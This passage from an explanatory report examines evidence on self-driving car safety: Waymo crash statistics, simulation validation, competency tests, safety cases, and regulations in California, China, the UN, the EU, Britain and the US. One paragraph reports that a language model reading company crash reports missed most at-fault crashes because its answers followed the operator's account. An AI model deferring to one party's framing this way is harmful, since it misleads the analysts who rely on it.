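| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to 2024 | Crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to 2024 | Crash with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crash with an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
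| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crash in which an airbag inflated | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, while the human benchmark predicts about 58. Chance can't explain a difference that large, or the 68% found by Teoh and colleagues (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

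But the size of the benefit depends heavily on which human crash rate is used as the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for injuries not reported to the police and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area and make neither adjustment. Correcting their rate only for unreported injuries raises it to about 1.9. The Waymo cars' rate of 0.67 is 64% below that figure, compared with 90% below Waymo's benchmark. The robotaxis still do better, but the human crash rate on the same streets is clearly the least certain number in the comparison.

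Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. About half of the driverless cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. Leaving out empty cars raises the driverless share to 44%, so they account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag inflates are down by as much as crashes with injuries. This is good evidence against the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the benefit.

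Waymo's smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes. Injuries in these crashes are down 48%, compared with 96% in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The robotaxi is usually the car in front. Teoh and colleagues found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car, and only 2 in which a Waymo car ran into the back of another vehicle. Jang, whose data include other companies, found the same pattern and no sign that unusual braking by the automated cars was causing it, but did not rule that out. A competency test with no car behind the tested one can't show whether the tested car's braking contributes to these crashes.

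Some differences come from samples too small to interpret. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% above the human rate. Its overall rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but this was based on only three crashes. Waymo's longer record has 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark, so the earlier cyclist result was probably chance.

The largest gap in the evidence remains the risk of death. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 over the same distance in the same places, so a fleet with the same risk would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

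The record also covers only Waymo's cars on city streets, with remote assistance and hardly any snow. It leaves out motorways, where Waymo says it has driven only a limited number of miles. It doesn't show whether other companies' cars are safe. Jang tried to include those companies by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, but the mix can't show whether their cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

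The reports come from the companies. When Jang used a language model to read them, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car had struck the other vehicle, because its answers tended to follow the operator's account. Jang therefore relied on the coded fields to determine which vehicle had struck the other.

Even a perfect comparison with human drivers would not settle how safe a self-driving system must be. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below the human average does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo says its crash data are not meant to establish whether its system is safe enough.

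### Whether simulation predicts the road record

Waymo's software passed the company's simulated tests and then had a good record on the road. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one company, and the software might have done as well on the road even if the tests were useless. To show that a test predicts safety, researchers would need either road records from many systems with different scores or a numerical forecast to compare with the actual results.

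According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, the company runs "simulated deployments", in which it replays recorded drives with a new software version and estimates how often the car would have crashed. It compares this estimate with human crash rates before a launch. Waymo does not appear to have published any comparison between its estimates and the crashes its fleet later had.

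Waymo checks individual simulated tests before each launch by repeating about 70 of its collision avoidance scenarios on a track, using the same software, and dummies for pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track runs, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. This is a sensible precaution because it makes the simulator err on the side of too many crashes, but for the same reason, a pass isn't evidence that the simulator produces the right number.

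The company has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are predictions about deaths, and the software's record on real roads is still too short to check them.

A proper check would take little effort. Before releasing a new version, a company could give an outsider its forecast of injury crashes over the next 20 million miles. Waymo's fleet would cover that distance in roughly five weeks and, at its present rate, have about 13 such crashes. If that forecast was right, the number would almost certainly fall between 7 and 21. If the true rate was twice the forecast, the number would usually exceed 21. Forecasts for each type of crash would take longer to check but would be more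 useful, because a total can be right by accident.

Michigan's estimate for Autoware has no road record to set against it, since no driverless fleet with that software has driven enough miles.

### What the tests can do

Most people who write competency tests don't claim that a pass proves safety. SAE International describes competence across a broad set of behaviours as evidence that increases confidence in "baseline safety performance". Kusano and colleagues say that their tests are not meant to estimate a crash rate, and Waymo, in an account of its methods, rejects any decision based on simulation alone or on driving alone. Koopman, a critic of the industry, wants a compulsory road test for skills such as stopping for school buses and at railway crossings. He accepts that passing it would not prove a vehicle safe, but the test would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road.

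The case for such a test is that a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose half of the systems tested are good and fail 0.1% of cases, while the other half are bad and fail 5%. To pass the test, a system must pass all 36 randomly chosen cases. Then 96% of the systems that fail the test are bad, and 86% of those that pass are good. A regulator who rejected every system that failed would keep out most of the bad ones and few of the good ones, but would be wrong to call the rest safe, because one in seven of them would be bad.

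A failure is also useful without a complete list of skills or a representative sample. If the case was realistic and the crash was avoidable, one collision shows that the system has a fault, and engineers can use the recording to start looking for the cause. The Michigan team needed only 33 simulated cases to find that Autoware usually hits pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

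## How regulators and safety cases use the results

Even if a company applying to run driverless taxis can show thousands of simulated passes, the regulator still has to ask whether the company tested the right situations, whether the simulator was accurate, and what happens when a car needs help. Most of the newest rules address these questions by requiring a safety case.

In a safety case, a company makes a claim about its system, divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For example, it might claim that its cars turn left safely in one city. It would then have to show that its test variants cover the left turns its cars will meet, that the software passed them, that the simulator matches reality, and that the cars on the road run the software it tested. The test passes support only the second of these claims. However many passes there are, they lose most of their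 value if the simulator doesn't match reality.

Safety cases come from older industries. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But a safety case can fail badly. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and so had missed the danger. A company that wants to launch a robotaxi service is also tempted to assume that its vehicles are safe.

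The best-known standard for self-driving safety cases is UL 4600, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020. Philip Koopman was its main author. UL 4600 has long lists of topics that a company's safety argument must either cover or explain leaving out, and it calls for an independent assessor. It sets no pass marks and no compulsory manoeuvres. After launch, the company must keep measuring whether its assumptions hold. For example, if the company assumes that remote agents answer correctly 999 times in 1,000, it has to count their mistakes.

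### What California asks for

California approved new rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now describe their safety case when they apply for a permit. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury.

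The evidence has to cover five areas: functional safety, safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Competency tests mostly belong to the second area, which concerns dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as misjudging a gap. The rules also list 14 core elements. Four of them bear directly on how a reader should interpret test results:

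| Element | What the company describes |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Where and when the system can drive, and how it recognises weather in which it has to stop |
| Verification and validation | How it runs tests and deals with failures, and possibly how the tests cover unsafe situations that nobody has identified yet |
| Safety management | How it handles risk over the product's whole life, with examples of incidents it detected and what it did about them |
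| Remote operations | When a car asks for help, how fast the answer comes, what the agent can see, and the average and longest delays |

The remote operations element would have been useful before the San Francisco power cut, especially because another section requires companies to explain how they decide the number of available agents. But the remote operations element doesn't specifically require companies to report how often agents give wrong answers, the relevant issue when a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January.

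The DMV's rules contain very little about driving skills. The 2015 draft defined behavioural competency, but the 2026 definitions omit the term, and the rules don't list manoeuvres that a car must perform. For driverless vehicles, the company certifies that it has designed the system to obey traffic law, except where safety requires otherwise, and to respond to emergency vehicles. Because the certificate covers the design, a company could sign it in good faith even if a software fault made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

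Before any road testing, the company must test its vehicles in controlled conditions that simulate each ODD "as closely as practicable". The text could mean a track, a computer simulation or both. The company decides whether the results make road testing reasonably safe. It must then complete 50,000 miles with a driver, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, before testing without one.

These distances are weak evidence of safety by themselves. At the Michigan rate of 3 crashes per million miles, a human driver would have about a one-in-seven chance of crashing in 50,000 miles. A system that crashed ten times as often would still have a 22% chance of covering that distance without a crash, and a higher chance if the test driver sometimes stepped in. Driving this far is enough to expose a very bad system, but the rest of the argument for safety has to come from other parts of the safety case.

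A company that wants to launch a full service needs another permit. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a robotaxi company first has to drive 50,000 miles without anyone in the driver's seat. It must also certify that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied they are safe. The DMV must approve the application if the paperwork is complete and the testing satisfies the department that there is no unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, points out that the rules never define "unreasonable risk". The DMV can consult outside experts, but it doesn't give the software a driving test as it does human learners.

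Simulation has a clearer role when a company wants to expand. To add an area or a type of road, or to raise top speed by more than 15 mph, the company must update its safety case. The supporting data may come from road tests or virtual simulation, but the company must still drive at least 25,000 test miles.

A new software release isn't on the list of changes that need DMV approval, so a routine update like the one that introduced the school bus fault would not by itself require a company to seek new approval. The omission is understandable, because companies release software often and some releases repair dangerous faults.

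### What happens after the permit

California's testing rules also collect evidence from the road that can be compared with a company's simulated results. Companies must report each time a test driver took over because the system had failed, even if their simulations predict that the car would have avoided a collision without the driver's help.

They must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s. Each report gives the distance to the object that triggered the braking and how fast the car was closing on it, so the DMV can calculate how much braking was necessary. If the car was closing at 10 m/s on an object 50 metres away, steady braking at 1 m/s² would have been enough, so braking at more than 5 m/s² suggests a fault. The report also has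 a category for braking with no recognised object. Most city streets have lower speed limits, so the rule excludes much of the driving that robotaxis do.

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who observes a self-driving car breaking a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". It works like this:

1. The officer confirms that the system was driving and records the alleged violation, the time, the place and the number plate.
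2. If the officer has stopped the car, the notice goes with the registration papers or to the company's staff at the scene. Otherwise the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.
3. The company passes the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous.
4. The DMV can ask for video, sensor data and the commands that the system gave to the brakes and steering. It can also ask about other incidents of the same type.

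The notice carries no fine, but it is useful as evidence because the time, place and sensor data are enough to rebuild the event as a test scenario. The number of notices is a poor measure of how often a fleet breaks the law. California's notice requires an officer to have seen the violation, so the count depends on how many officers are watching. In Austin, by contrast, cameras on the school buses recorded the violations.

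If the DMV finds a problem, it can reduce the fleet, shorten its operating hours, require a person in the car again, or remove an area, road type or kind of weather from the ODD. To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem. A competency test that includes new cases is well suited to producing that data.

### China's three checks

China has gone further towards outside testing. It published its first compulsory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024 and covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automatic parking.

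A company has to pass three checks. Reviewers assess whether the company can manage safety. Auditors go through its safety file. Then a third party runs confirmatory tests in simulation, on a track and on the road.

*China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that the file describes what the system does and how it works, the risks the company has identified, and the measures it has taken against them. A 17-page appendix explains how to compile the file. Regulators can periodically review the company's safety management, which must cover design, software updates and suppliers.

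The company must also complete its own simulations, closed-course tests and road trials before it deploys a self-driving function, according to Cheng (2026) in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*. The third party's tests therefore add to a much larger body of private results, and can show when a company's file describes a better system than the one it built.

SESEC reports that the Chinese standard sets requirements for specific scenarios, including the manoeuvre that brings a car to a minimal risk condition, and includes test scenarios suited to Chinese traffic. Separate companion standards govern the confirmatory tests. The overall benchmark is a competent, attentive human driver. This is less demanding than the UN rules' "competent and careful" driver if "attentive" means only that the driver reacts promptly once a danger appears. The wording alone doesn't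 make clear whether a car must also slow down before any danger appears, such as when it passes a row of parked vans.

Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, told Xiao and Ge that the benchmark would help stop carmakers from treating customers as test subjects. It will do so only if the confirmatory tests are hard enough that a car could fail them, which nobody will know until companies start applying.

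### The United Nations rules

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules in June 2026, because its members control vehicle safety in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The other is a global technical regulation that can serve as a model for national law in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

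Both require much the same of a manufacturer. According to UNECE's summary of the proposed global version, the manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the driving system virtually, on a track and on real roads, and document a safety case showing that it can safely perform the complete driving task. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles in service and report on them. UNECE also summarises an amendment of 10 June, which concerns how the manufacturer describes what the system does after a failure, such as switching to a backup or turning off some functions.

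Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules prescribe no fixed test procedures. An approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, while a designated assessor may do so under the global technical regulation. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adds that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more testing. For example, a regulator who doubts a company's left-turn results could ask for a demonstration of that manoeuvre.

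How thorough these checks are will depend on who carries them out. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether certain duties of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from another country. The British delegate replied that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. If that authority is lenient, the others may never examine the evidence it accepted.

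Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The UN notified governments of it on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the treaty gives them six months to object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It will then apply in every member country that hasn't opted out. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed both sets of rules but warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

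### Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union already had its own rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Unlike the UN rules, its 2022 text includes a list of scenarios and tests, such as lane changes, cut-ins, and not braking hard for something the car could safely drive over. Authorities apply the parts that fit the vehicle's ODD and also audit the company's safety management and documents.

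The 2022 text also suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A fleet would need to drive 750 million miles on the road without a death to demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence. No approval authority can wait for that, so the target serves as a goal that the safety case must argue the system will meet.

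Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024, self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act contains no list of driving tests and leaves the detailed requirements to later rules. The government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027, with a permit scheme for earlier passenger services.

The United States has no federal test of whether a self-driving system can drive. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. A car can meet every equipment standard and still misjudge a left turn. NHTSA has finished a research project on how 81 of the standards could apply to vehicles with unusual designs, which helps companies whose taxis have no steering wheel.

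This could change. In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft UN regulation, including how the American position might relate to future domestic rules. For now, the agency acts mainly after something has gone wrong, through investigations and recalls, and relies heavily on companies' own incident reports. NHTSA (2026) has applied to renew the reporting requirement for three years in a streamlined form. If the federal order ends, California will still require companies testing there to file the reports required by the order's June 2025 version.

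The rules differ most in who runs the tests:

| Rules | Who runs the tests | Who sees the results | Is there a fixed list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company | The DMV and any experts it consults; the public may obtain an edited version | No |
| China, from July 2027 | The company, then a third party | Regulators and the third party | Some set scenarios, with companion test standards |
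| UN Regulation No. 185 | The company, with possible checks by the authority | The authority that grants approval | No |
| European Union, 2022 text | The company and the approval authority | The approval authority | Yes, adjusted to the ODD |
| US federal law | The company | NHTSA, if it asks | No |

Outsiders see little test evidence under any of these rules. California lets companies remove trade secrets from the version of an application that the public can request, though they have to justify each removal. Test scenarios and failure rates are among the details companies would most want to remove.

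### Where Waymo puts its test results

Waymo has published more about its method than most companies, though not the full safety case. Its 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* divides the hazards into three layers. The architectural layer covers the vehicle and its components, the behavioural layer covers how the car drives, and the operational layer covers how the service is run. Competency tests support the argument about the behavioural layer. They provide no evidence about whether a brake line will leak, and little about whether an agent in Michigan will misread a picture of a school bus.

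The paper also says that a company has to defend its choice of criteria. Meeting all of them isn't enough if they leave a hazard out, so the safety case has to argue that the criteria are sufficient together and that the methods for checking them are credible. From the evidence that Waymo has published elsewhere, part of the behavioural argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What still needs other evidence |
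|---|---|---|
| The car handles emergencies caused by others at least as well as an attentive driver | It met Waymo's criterion in all 35 groups of scenarios | Emergencies that the car itself causes |
| The scenarios represent what the car will meet | The team compared them with 419 simulated collisions and added what was missing | Situations that neither the cars nor the databases have recorded |
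| The simulator doesn't make the software look too good | Engineers repeated about 70 scenarios on a track | Crashes too violent to stage |
| The fleet's overall crash rate will be acceptable | Simulated deployments using recorded drives | A comparison of those forecasts with later crashes |

The 13,000 scenarios support only one of the four rows, and any of the other three could fail without changing the pass rate. An assessor would probably learn more from an afternoon examining the last column than from another thousand passes.

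*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a 2025 paper by Waymo's researchers, covers the approval of individual software releases. It treats each approval as an assessment of the remaining risk, using a set of criteria that other companies could adopt. California doesn't require a new application for each release, and this process fills that gap. But Waymo itself decides whether a release meets the criteria, and it has an interest in launching the release.

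### A public test or a private one

If one company passes 99.9% of its own scenarios and another passes 98%, a regulator can't conclude that the first has the better system, because the second may have written harder scenarios. A public test that was the same for every company would remove this problem. Universities, journalists and insurers could check the results, and a small company could find out what it had to achieve without guessing what would satisfy an official.

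The usual objection to a standard test is that developers would train for it, although secret cases and a limit on attempts reduce that problem. Writing one test that suits every system is harder. A driverless truck that never leaves the motorway shouldn't have to handle a roundabout. In a standard track test, Waymo's sensors detected the hidden dummy so early that the intended emergency never happened. Public lists also become outdated, because a committee may take years to add a case such as a flooded road, while a company can add it to its own list the week after floodwater carries away one of its cars.

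Private tests avoid these problems because engineers write them for their own cars and streets and can revise them with every release. Waymo's scenario set is far larger than anything a public body is likely to maintain. But the people who choose the scenarios, run the simulator and judge the results all work for the same company. They can be honest and still get safety wrong, as did the team that wrote the Nimrod safety case, who believed the aircraft was safe.

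A regulator can check a company's private tests without repeating all of them. Suppose a company submits 10,000 passes, of which 5% should have been failures. If the regulator picks 60 at random and has them rerun under its supervision, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongly passed test. The reruns would take a few hours of computing, and the prospect of them would give companies a strong reason to report honestly. Some should take place on a track or in another simulator, because the company's own simulator would repeat its mistakes.

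Random reruns cover only the scenarios that the company wrote, so the regulator also needs its own. Police notices, crash reports and other companies' recalls are good sources. If one company's cars fail to stay stopped for an officer's hand signal, the regulator should test every other company on that scenario the following month.

The best arrangement is probably a short public test that every system must pass, plus a large private one that the regulator can sample and add to. China's confirmatory tests come closest to this, and the UN rules allow it but don't require it. California already collects much of the information needed for such tests through its braking reports and police notices, but it has no procedure for turning that information into tests that every company must run.
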